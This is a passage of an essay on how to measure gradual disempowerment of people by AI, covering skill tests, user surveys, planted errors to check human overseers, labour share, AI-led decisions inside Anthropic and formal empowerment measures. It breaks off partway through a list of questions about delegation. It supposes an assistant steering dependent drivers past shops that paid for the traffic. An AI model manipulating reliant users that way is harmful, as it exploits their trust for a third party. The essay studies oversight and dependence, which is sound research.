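These results make it hard to infer a decline in people's skills from how much they delegate to AI. People seem to learn when they do the thinking themselves, whether or not they have AI available. Fan considers this only a strong candidate explanation, because the trials randomly assigned tools or types of feedback but could not assign how hard people thought. Much of the research is also weak. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21 percent had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power.

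*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has a much larger sample of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. It looks for a pattern in users' practice records that suggests reliance on AI. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better without AI.

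The likely explanation is selection. Programmers can't reach these competitions without the skill, so the qualifiers are mostly people who used AI to support their practice, not to avoid it. The study is observational, and Codeforces itself doesn't supervise users, so some of the measured growth in skill may include help from AI. Still, the study is a useful warning for anyone building an indicator from usage records, because the same behaviour went with slower learning in one group and better unaided performance in another, and only results without AI could tell the groups apart.

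### Asking people about their own skills

Asking people how much ability they have lost is cheaper than testing them, but their answers may not measure that loss. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, how well people knew their own minds, and how capable they felt. Only the score for feeling capable fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Within that scale, agreement fell most (by 0.12) on a statement about building new skills and knowledge. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly than before, which is different from feeling that they had become less able.

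The fall was 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24, but press accounts differ on what that figure measures. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), applies it to the whole capability scale. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), applies it to the single statement about new skills. Both describe it as three times the average fall. The first reading fits the arithmetic, since the average fall was 0.09 on the whole scale and 0.12 on the single statement.

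Either way, the decline is weak evidence that AI is making young people less able. Many of them start a course or a job in September, and being a beginner would lower most people's confidence. Anthropic didn't survey a comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and it didn't test anyone's skills. It also found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. 凤凰网 reports that people whose use increased felt slightly more capable. A warning system based on amount of use would therefore not have identified the people who felt their abilities were declining.

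How deliberately people used AI was more informative. In March, people who felt in control of their AI use and used it more by choice than by habit tended to feel more capable (a correlation of 0.21) and to know their own minds (0.36). By September, people were significantly less likely to agree that they controlled how much they used AI or that using it was a considered choice, although the overall score for deliberate use had not changed significantly. Losing control over use might be an early sign of dependence, but six months of answers from a self-selected group aren't enough to show that.

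Anthropic also interviewed 535 of the users about their skills. Four in five said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, and 15 percent said that at least one had deteriorated. People aged 18 to 24 reported deterioration more often (25 percent) than those aged 45 and over (7 percent). The skills people said they were losing included programming, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory.

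According to 虎嗅网, 69 percent of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39 percent for improved skills. An unaided test would miss what someone has gained if they can build an app only with Claude. But people who had handed a skill to AI or felt it deteriorating did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that they may have started to count the AI's abilities as their own. If so, perceived capability would be a poor warning sign, because people could go on feeling capable as long as the AI kept working.

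Surveys of a wider public give similarly mixed answers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll that Elon University conducted in May among 1,505 American adults, of whom 1,163 used AI chatbots. Among the users, 39 percent said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Yet 42 percent said AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8 percent said it had made it worse. The first two groups may not overlap, since together they make up less than 100 percent of users. But the same person could quite possibly feel both dependent and sharper, especially if they judge their thinking by what they produce with AI.

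People were more pessimistic about others, with only 15 percent of adults confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. A government indicator based on these answers would look fairly reassuring if the survey asked people about themselves and alarming if it asked about others, but neither question would test how well anyone thinks.

In a survey of 299 employees at British organisations that had introduced AI tools, daily users were the most likely to report deferring to AI and having difficulty doing tasks on their own. Frequent use might weaken people's skills, or employees who already struggled with their work may have had more reason to use AI every day. A survey conducted only once can't separate these explanations.

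Self-reports would be more useful alongside a test. In Anthropic's March survey, for instance, 69 percent said they could easily go a whole day without AI, but nobody asked them to try. If people predicted their score before taking a test without AI, researchers could see who was overconfident and who, like the third bookkeeper, could do more than they thought.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The study measured loneliness, which fell slightly in the fourteen-day group, but did not test skills. It shows that a few hundred people will go without AI for two weeks, which is long enough for researchers to test them before and after and see whether weakened skills recover.

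During those two weeks, some participants asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. So a bookkeeper who fails an unaided test may still be able to get help from a colleague, if the colleague hasn't lost the skill too.

### Testing a population every year

Some countries already test their citizens' abilities repeatedly. The Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia (HILDA) Survey follows more than 17,000 people and sometimes gives them short cognitive tests. According to Pursuit's *Young Australians are the only age group whose thinking scores are falling* (2026), between 2012 and 2024 the scores of people aged 15 to 24 fell from 4 to 3.8 out of 7 on a memory task and from 55.4 to 52.7 out of 110 on a processing speed test. Scores in other age groups stayed fairly constant.

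This shows that a national survey can detect a small decline in one age group, but the decline alone does not identify its cause. It is not evidence about AI, because ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, ten years into the period. If the survey had begun in 2022, many people would probably have blamed chatbots for the decline.

A closer model is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving in representative samples of each country's adults. It runs only about once a decade, so an early warning system would need a shorter, more frequent test. That test could also use tasks that people now often give to AI, such as writing a complaint to a landlord, finding the cheaper of two loans or spotting a false claim in a news story.

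These tests would need to be supervised. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests. A government that relied on an online test taken at home might see scores rise and conclude that its citizens were becoming more capable.

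The tests with and without AI would also have to be comparable. In the records of 181 university students, Fan found much higher scores on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, stakes and timing, so Fan couldn't attribute the gap to AI.

The size of the sample depends on how small a fall the survey needs to detect. Suppose it tests new people each year and compares the two averages. The number needed in each year is roughly

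n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²,

where d is the fall in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the survey an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall that is real.

For a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, half the size of the effect in the second fractions experiment, this comes to about 1,570 people a year. Such a fall would move an average person to about the 46th percentile of the previous year's scores. No one would notice it in a colleague, but five years of such falls would move the average person to about the 31st percentile of the original scores.

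Testing the same people in both years requires far fewer participants, because differences between people largely cancel out. If people's scores in the two years correlate at 0.8, the study needs a fifth as many participants.

| Yearly fall (standard deviations) | New people each year | Same people in both years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 | 79 |
| 0.10 | 1,568 | 314 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 1,255 |

The smaller samples make retesting the same people look somewhat easier than it is. People usually do better on a test they have taken before, which could hide a real decline. Many also drop out, and those who return might not be typical. If only 28 percent returned, as in Anthropic's panel, the survey would have to start with about 1,100 people to end up with 314.

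Retesting the same people would detect an experienced bookkeeper's loss of skill but could miss a trainee who enters the workforce after the survey has begun. Testing new people each year would detect a less skilled generation but couldn't show whether any individual had got worse. A good survey would probably do both, retesting a core group and drawing a new sample each year.

All of these numbers are for detecting a fall in scores, whatever its cause. Testing whether scores fell faster among heavy users of AI than among light users would take more tests, because the survey would have to compare the changes in the two groups. With equal groups and new people each year, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between those changes would take about 12,500 tests instead of 3,100. Even then, heavy users might differ from light users in other ways that affect their scores. Fan recommends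 planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and recruiting thousands of people who consent to have their usage records linked to their test results. A company could also randomly give some users an assistant that offers hints by default, which would help separate the effect of AI from existing differences between heavy and light users.

### Planting mistakes for people to catch

A test without AI poorly reflects many jobs, because the worker will have an AI and is there to check it. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might review decisions that an AI has drafted. Claimants depend on her noticing when the AI has misread someone's income, not on whether she could write fifty decisions a day by hand.

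The post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. The office could slip fifty drafts with known mistakes into the caseworkers' normal work each year, and stop any they approve from reaching a claimant. If the caseworkers caught 45 one year and 35 the next, their detection rate would have fallen from 90 to 70 percent. Usage records would not show this decline, because a person would still be approving every decision.

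The caseworker may miss a mistake even if she still has the skill to catch it. She may have stopped reading closely because the AI is nearly always right, or because she has two minutes for each file. The office could find out by giving her the same file again and telling her it contains an error. If she finds it, she still has the skill and needs more time or a reason to look, but if she can't, she needs training. Planting similar mistakes in drafts by human colleagues would show whether she trusts the AI more than she trusts people.

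These tests are better evidence of societal disempowerment than a set of fraction problems, because the caseworker's mistakes become the state's decisions about other people. They would also check people's claims about how careful they are. In the Elon University poll, two-thirds of users said they compared AI answers with other sources, but nobody knows how many errors they caught.

Planted mistakes have limits too. A reader who commented on the post objected that they would mostly cover kinds of failure someone had already thought of. The same reader pointed out that oversight can fail even when the overseer does everything right. A caseworker may flag the error, but the office may still send the letter because it responds too slowly or fears liability if it admits a mistake. The claimant would be no better off, even though the caseworker's detection rate was perfect.

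## The case for measuring institutions instead of users

A country's citizens could all use AI sensibly and still lose much of their influence over the state and the economy. They might check its answers, keep their skills and make their own decisions about love and money. Meanwhile, the benefits office might stop asking caseworkers to review drafts and let an AI agent settle claims by itself. Banks might let agents set the terms of loans, and ministers might pass bills that an AI drafted. The citizens would still do well on any test of their skills, and their chat records would look healthy.

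This possibility is the main reason to measure institutions. Usage records could easily miss it, because an agent that settles claims or a program that sends a firm's invoices to Claude may have no user whose dependence anyone could rate. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten interactions between businesses' own software and Claude were automated. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI".

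Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators covering the economy, culture and politics instead. They admit that these indicators lack an external reference point. There is no society with a known amount of human influence to check them against, the way a thermometer can be checked in boiling water.

### Labour share

The best-developed measure on the list is labour share, the part of the value an economy produces that goes to people for their work. If a bakery buys flour for $40 and sells the bread for $100, it has added $60 of value. If it pays its bakers $36, its labour share is 60 percent. A country's labour share roughly indicates how much its economy still needs people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need keeps institutions responsive.

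Labour's share of income is at a record low in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides labour compensation by the value that businesses outside farming add. The result was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A broader Commerce Department measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

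These figures are lower than the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century, but the 60 percent uses a different definition, so the gap doesn't measure a fall. The record lows within each series are better evidence that the share is unusually small.

To see what moves it, it helps to write the share another way. Dividing both pay and value added by the quantity produced gives

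labour share = labour cost per unit of output / price per unit of output.

The labour share therefore falls whenever prices rise faster than labour costs per unit of output. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and unit labour costs fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. Hourly pay must have risen at a rate of about 2.9 percent, more slowly than output per hour. If prices rose at an annual rate of 2 percent, the labour share would have fallen from 52.8 to about 52.4 percent that quarter.

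AI may have caused some of that productivity growth, but the labour share can also fall without any growth in productivity. If the bakery raises its prices and its value added goes from $60 to $70, while the bakers do the same work for the same $36, its labour share drops from 60 to 51 percent.

A change in the mix of industries has a similar effect. Suppose restaurants pay out 70 percent of their value added to workers and oil companies pay out 20 percent. If oil grows from a tenth of this economy to a fifth, the overall labour share falls from 65 to 60 percent, although it hasn't changed in either industry. The Commerce Department's measure also includes the rental value of people's homes in its total, so higher rents lower the workers' share. It counts the earnings of the self-employed separately from employees' pay, so an accountant who leaves a firm to work for herself lowers the share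 too. The American labour share also fell markedly in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT.

AI could lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. A boom in data centres brings large profits to chipmakers, and those profits count as income from capital. Labour's share could also stay steady while most people lost their influence, because it includes executives' salaries. If a few thousand people who managed AI systems earned enough, their pay could offset the lost wages of millions.

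If a government had promised to raise an alarm when labour share hit a record low, it would have had to do so in 2026 without knowing whether AI was responsible. The government could learn more by checking whether the share had fallen further in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a similar comparison of how wealth is distributed between "AI-heavy and human-centric industries".

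### AI's share of GDP

Because labour share doesn't show who or what replaced the workers, Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital. Standard national accounts don't divide income this way. When a company pays for an AI service, the money becomes revenue for the AI company, which divides it between its staff, suppliers and owners. If AI saves the customer money, the saving may show up as profit, which looks the same as profit from a new warehouse.

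Someone would therefore have to define AI's share. Suppose a publisher pays human translators $1 million a year, then replaces them with an AI that translates ten times as much for $50,000. AI's contribution could be the $50,000 it costs, the $1 million of wages it replaced, or the $10 million that people would have charged for the same work, which is 200 times the AI's cost.

The first figure is the easiest to collect, but it would be a poor warning sign. If competition halved the price of AI and companies then used 50 percent more of it, their spending would fall by a quarter. AI would be doing more of the economy's work while its measured share shrank. The second figure seems closest to what matters for disempowerment, since it estimates how much less the publisher needs people. But it gets harder to calculate over time, as people forget what the translators cost.

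### Corporate decisions and spending

Income is only an indirect sign of control, so Kulveit and colleagues also propose counting the major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. They give no figures, and a statistics office that wanted some would first have to define "major". If it counted only decisions that need a board's approval, it would miss an AI that sets all of a supermarket's prices and picks all its suppliers while the directors still vote on every new store. No single price is a major decision, but together the prices probably affect shoppers and farmers more than one new store does.

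The office would also have to define "mainly". If a board approves all forty of an AI's recommendations in a year, it may have considered each one carefully or read none of them. The minutes alone wouldn't show which, but the company could find out by planting a bad recommendation, as the benefits office could with its drafts. A new law requiring a director's signature could also reduce the number of decisions officially credited to AI without changing who made them.

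Unsupervised spending by AI looks easier to count because banks and payment companies already record transactions, but they may not know whether a person approved each one. If a manager gives an agent $100,000 a month for advertising and lets it choose what to buy, the manager has supervised the total but not the individual purchases. Counting every purchase that no person individually approved would be a clear rule, but it would include automated share trading, which is much older than today's agents. The indicator might then jump during a volatile week in the stock market.

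### Culture, law and government

For culture, the main proposal is to measure the share of widely consumed content that people rather than AI primarily created. Consumption matters because if AI makes 90 percent of new songs but gets 5 percent of the listening, people still make most of the music that gets heard. Streaming services know what people listen to, but they would need honest labels or reliable detection to know who made it. Better detection could make AI's share appear to jump suddenly. Many works would also be hard to classify, since a songwriter might take the chorus from an AI and write the verses herself.

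The total amount of human culture would be a misleading substitute. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the current position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant and widely distributed than ever, while the cultures themselves remain marginal within modern states. Even the human share could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues expect some human creators to start catering to AI audiences, much as people now make videos to suit a recommendation algorithm. People would still make the work but would have less influence over which kinds succeed.

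In politics, the easiest proposal to carry out is tracking how complex legislation is, as a proxy for whether people can understand it, but this seems the least useful of all the proposed measures by itself. Laws are public, so a program could count their length, cross-references and undefined terms back through several decades. However, much tax law was already incomprehensible before AI. A complicated compromise between parties could raise the measure, and AI could lower it by drafting in clear, simple sentences, so a parliament that let AI write all its laws might appear to be returning power to its citizens.

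The role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces is closer to the concern about societal disempowerment than individual users' dependence is. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Counting the institutions that use AI would miss this kind of reliance, because a court that uses it to transcribe hearings would count the same as one that uses it to propose sentences.

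Counting how often judges follow an AI's proposal would be better but still ambiguous. A judge who agrees with the AI 95 percent of the time may be deferring to it, or the AI may have become good at predicting what she would have decided anyway. A court could have judges write down a provisional sentence in some randomly chosen cases before they see the proposal. If they then changed a third of those sentences to match the AI's, the AI would clearly be influencing their decisions. However, this would require an experiment in each court rather than a statistic that a government already collects.

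Kulveit and colleagues also want to know whether traditional democratic mechanisms still work. A planning authority could report how often residents' objections change its decisions, which would cover both those that AI distorted and those that officials ignored. But the rate might also fall because a new government had a large majority and strong opinions about housing.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

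At least one institution has published an estimate of how much of its own work it has handed to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision.

Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the important distinction is between AI that collaborates with people and AI that leads by making more of the consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. The figure therefore measures how far an institution has handed decisions to AI, not how much work Claude produces.

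The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may exaggerate a more gradual change, because the measure has a sharp cutoff. Suppose Claude counts as leading a project when it makes more than half of the important decisions. If its share rose from 45 to 55 percent in 26 projects out of 100 and stayed the same in the rest, the headline figure would rise from 0 to 26 percent, while Claude's average share of decisions would rise by only 2.6 percentage points. Publishing the average as well would show how much of the jump was real. It would also help to have people rate a sample of the work, since a model's ratings of who led a project may change when Anthropic replaces the model.

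Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that researchers may have handed over more decisions because Claude's judgment improved. It compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If people delegate more as AI's judgment improves, testing that judgment could give earlier warning than counting the decisions AI makes, although one company's experience is limited evidence.

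METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has partly checked how much AI contributes to Anthropic's research by studying the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, according to a summary by Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI risk. This finding is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, if people still lead the most important parts. A count of work handed to AI would need to weight tasks by importance to show whether they do.

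METR's review also shows how much an outside measure depends on the institution's cooperation. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers, which may well be true. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

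Asking employees would be simpler, but METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends using several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly. They include how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour, which amounts to measuring the labour share within one laboratory. Companies could show the most sensitive measures only to governments or auditors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this kind of automation currently comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases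 of information from companies".

An AI company is also an unusual institution because it knows its own tools well, wants to use them and has records that its models can read. A benefits office could use the same method by rating a sample of claims each month for whether a caseworker or an AI made the decisions that mattered. If the share decided by AI rose from 1 to 26 percent, that would be much more direct evidence that citizens were losing influence over the state than the same rise at an AI company.

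### Dashboards

A few websites try to collect such figures. One of them, *Tracking AI Influence*, is explicitly about gradual disempowerment. It aims to monitor indicators of AI's growing influence across economic, cultural and social systems, alongside news about AI in government, business and society. But a rise in AI's influence doesn't always mean a fall in people's influence. An AI that helps thousands of tenants appeal against unfair evictions has considerable influence on the courts, but the tenants have gained some too.

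Globaia's dashboard covers AI risk more generally. Its section on AI's role in making AI gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. These numbers measure how fast AI is improving, so they are only background to the question of who controls a society. They also come from one review of one company, and updating them would require someone to spend another few months inside a laboratory, even though the dashboard can refresh daily.

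### Slow statistics and individual habits

Institutional statistics can arrive several weeks late and need small corrections, but this would hardly matter for a change that takes years. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported on 6 August that labour share had been 52.9 percent between April and June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now gives 52.8 percent, presumably after a revision. People who favour usage records can point to a more serious delay, the time between workers handing tasks to AI and employers cutting jobs or wages. Usage records could be most useful during that time.

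They can also reply that institutions change because the people in them change their habits. A minister who asks AI which bill to support is a user, and so is a judge who asks it what sentence to impose. Anthropic's figure probably rose because many researchers let Claude make decisions they used to make themselves. Even Kulveit and colleagues include some measures of individuals. They want to track how common and deep people's relationships with AI become, and to monitor more closely how AI systems influence their users.

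This reply is convincing for institutions where employees adopt AI one by one. If caseworkers gradually stop editing an AI's drafts, and the office later decides that it doesn't need caseworkers, their usage records would have given some warning. But the office might buy an agent and dismiss the whole team within a month. The caseworkers would have had no habit of relying on AI, and the first sign would be in the payroll records. The agent's provider would have a record of every claim, but it might not know which of the agent's outputs the office treated as final decisions, and only the office could supply that information.

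## The case that heavy use is not loss of power

Suppose the benefits office's AI agent pays valid claims within a day, where the caseworkers took six weeks. AI now makes nearly all the decisions, but many claimants would feel they had gained, because they can pay their rent on time. Anyone who calls this a loss of power has to explain what those claimants can no longer do.

Powerful people have always delegated. A chief executive and a figurehead king may both have all their letters written for them, which gives them the same delegation rate. But only the executive can send a letter back or dismiss the person who drafted it.

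The online post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. An index that rose with adoption would count some progress as harm. For example, a tenant with dyslexia might have ignored her landlord's letters for years. If AI now answers every one and she gets her boiler repaired, her delegation rate has risen from 0 to 100 percent, but she has gained influence over her landlord. The post suggests adding other evidence to adoption figures, such as interviews with users, which might reveal the repair as well as the delegation.

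### Skills that people can afford to lose

Sharma and colleagues don't consider a sailor less empowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars if the sailor has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. They also don't count all deference as disempowering, since children reasonably defer to their parents. By this standard, a fall in scores on a test without AI would be a sign of disempowerment only with evidence that people needed the lost skill for one of those purposes.

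GPS is a favourable example for the sceptics because it gives the ship's position and leaves the sailor to choose the course. An AI assistant often recommends the course too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows every turn and cannot work out the route alone.

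The driver still wants to go to the same places and still gets there. But Oberman counts this as a loss, because the driver has got out of the habit of overruling the advice. How much that matters depends on what the assistant does next. If the company running it began routing cars past shops that paid for the traffic, a driver who knew the town would notice, but one who had forgotten it might not.

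### What heavy users report

If delegating to AI reduced people's influence, the people who delegate most might be expected to feel it first. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to up to 20 sampled sessions per user from mid-May to early June 2026. It asked them how they expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction.

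People who handed whole tasks to AI more often were more optimistic about all six, especially pay and finding a new job. They were also more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable (57 percent of all respondents thought so), and about as likely as everyone else to report learning more with AI (68 percent overall). The autonomy result helps the sceptics most, because it is the closest to a measure of control.

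The people most enthusiastic about AI may simply be the ones who delegate most. Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, and the results barely changed, but an early user isn't necessarily an enthusiast. The sample is also unusual, since about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Anthropic also left out infrequent users, so the sample would not include a translator who lost her clients to AI and stopped using Claude.

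Even in a perfect sample, optimism about next year wouldn't be evidence of retained control. A translator who finishes twice as many jobs with AI may be right to expect higher pay, whether or not anyone will need her in five years. Kulveit and colleagues also project that pay will rise at first, so both they and the sceptics could have predicted these answers. Respondents were less optimistic about other people. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent.

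Interviews give a fuller picture of what people think they have gained from AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the work and employs several of the researchers. The main participants, all daily chatbot users, recorded three experiences with AI on video and then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. The researchers later interviewed 12 of them again.

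People most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sort these gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and dealing with institutions and other complex systems. One parent in Singapore had used AI to learn what to ask the clinicians treating his son's autism, and no longer felt out of control. A delegation index could not count this greater sense of control as a gain.

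However, gains in dealing with institutions were less common than the other kinds. People felt more capable in their own lives, but they seldom felt that AI gave them more influence over the labour market, the government or technology itself. A German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. This pattern weakens the sceptics' case, because societal disempowerment is a loss of that kind of influence.

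The interviews also give reason to doubt that people would stop using AI if it weren't helping them. A business owner in the United States asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, perhaps rightly, since she also credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult. But if people keep using AI even after serious failures, heavy use is weak evidence that it is doing what they want.

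People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called her chatbot her "big sister". Some people who were already secure and confident reported no gain. An indicator based on how empowered people feel could therefore be highest among those with the least to fall back on if the AI failed them. Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains might be illusory, or might weaken people's abilities later.

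### Measuring power mathematically

Feelings are a poor guide here, so it would help to measure power itself. One attempt is empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the person's action and S′ is the state that follows. I is mutual information, which is how many bits you learn about the later state from knowing the action. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, because the aim is to measure what the person could do, whatever they actually do. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, explains that the later state is what the person can sense, so influence they can never perceive doesn't count.

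A person holding a remote control with four buttons, each of which always produces a different outcome, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons did the same thing, there would be three distinct outcomes and the person would have about 1.6 bits. If all four did the same thing, the person would have zero bits.

The person has 2 bits of empowerment even if the buttons are unlabeled and she doesn't know what they do. The post on measuring disempowerment makes the same point with a remote control for the whole universe, which wouldn't give its owner much power without labels. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, address part of this problem by separating objective empowerment, which depends on what the buttons really do, from subjective empowerment, which depends on what the person believes they do. If she thinks each button is equally likely to have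 any of the effects, she has 2 bits of objective empowerment and no subjective empowerment.

Subjective empowerment has the opposite fault. If every button were mislabeled, she would believe she had 2 bits of control but would never get what she wanted. Wilson and colleagues want to measure "true empowerment", or what a person can actually do, but have no working definition of it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring in goals. Their measure, POWER, is roughly a person's average ability to achieve many different goals from where they are now:

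POWER = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V* − R)

For each goal, V* is the most reward the person can expect from now on, and R is the reward for her present state, which she can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose each button leads to a lasting outcome, and the person wants only one of the four outcomes, which is worth 1 to her and is equally likely to be any of them. Her POWER is 1 if all four buttons work and 0.5 if only two do.

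This definition assumes she always presses the best button, so removing the labels wouldn't lower her score, even though she would then succeed only one time in four. The score also depends on which goals the analyst includes, as Turner and colleagues point out. If the analyst assumed that everyone wanted the first outcome, a remote with only the first button would score 1. A government that drew up the list of goals could make its citizens look powerful by leaving out whatever it didn't want to give them.

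Still, leaving goals out seems worse. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an AI that can offer a person one of two sets of controls for three steps. The first has seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. She can flip one or do nothing at each step, so she has eight choices per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. The second lets her achieve any of her four goals but gives her only 3.7 bits. An AI told to maximise her empowerment would give her the useless switches. A benefits website would have the same fault if it let claimants change every colour on the page but not appeal a decision.

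Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a statistic that a company could compute from its records. It compares how often people get what they were trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose claimants could want any of four outcomes, and each case ends in just one of them. If 80 percent get the one they wanted, against 25 percent by chance, the statistic is about 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. But because it measures any difference from chance, it is also about 0.42 bits if nobody gets what they wanted. Anyone using it would need to know what each person wanted and report the success rate alongside the statistic.

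### What a person can still guarantee

A high success rate can hide dependence. A driver who follows every instruction reaches her destination every time, as long as the directions are good. Oberman therefore defines a person's power as what they can guarantee no matter what the AI advises.

In his model, a person follows the AI's advice in a fraction ε of decisions, and this fraction changes with use:

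next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly each round of advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose a driver starts with no reliance, and that η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02 per week. After ten weeks she follows the advice about 60 percent of the time, and eventually about 83 percent. If she could always find her own way, and bad advice would always lead her astray, the share of trips she can guarantee falls from 100 percent to 40 and then to 17, although a record of her arrivals would show no change.

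A sceptic could reply that airline passengers can guarantee even less, since the pilot could take them anywhere, yet few people think of flying as a loss of power. This seems right, but passengers have protections that the model leaves out, such as rival airlines, safety inspectors and trains. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. A driver might guess from an odd recommendation that there is traffic ahead and choose another way round it. Oberman's measure is useful for finding where people depend on AI, but it is too strict to serve as an alarm by itself.

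All of these measures are hard to apply outside small models, because they require a list of what a person could do and what would follow from each action. They also mostly deal with one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an AI's help to its user can disempower a bystander. For example, a navigation app might save drivers ten minutes by routing them down a quiet street, filling it with traffic for someone who lives there.

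### Four questions about delegation

The formal measures do suggest what to ask about delegation. Imagine a café owner who lets an agent order all her supplies. Four abilities would help show whether she is more like the chief executive or the king, and a survey or test could turn each into a question:

1. Prediction: how often can people tell roughly what the AI will do before it does it?
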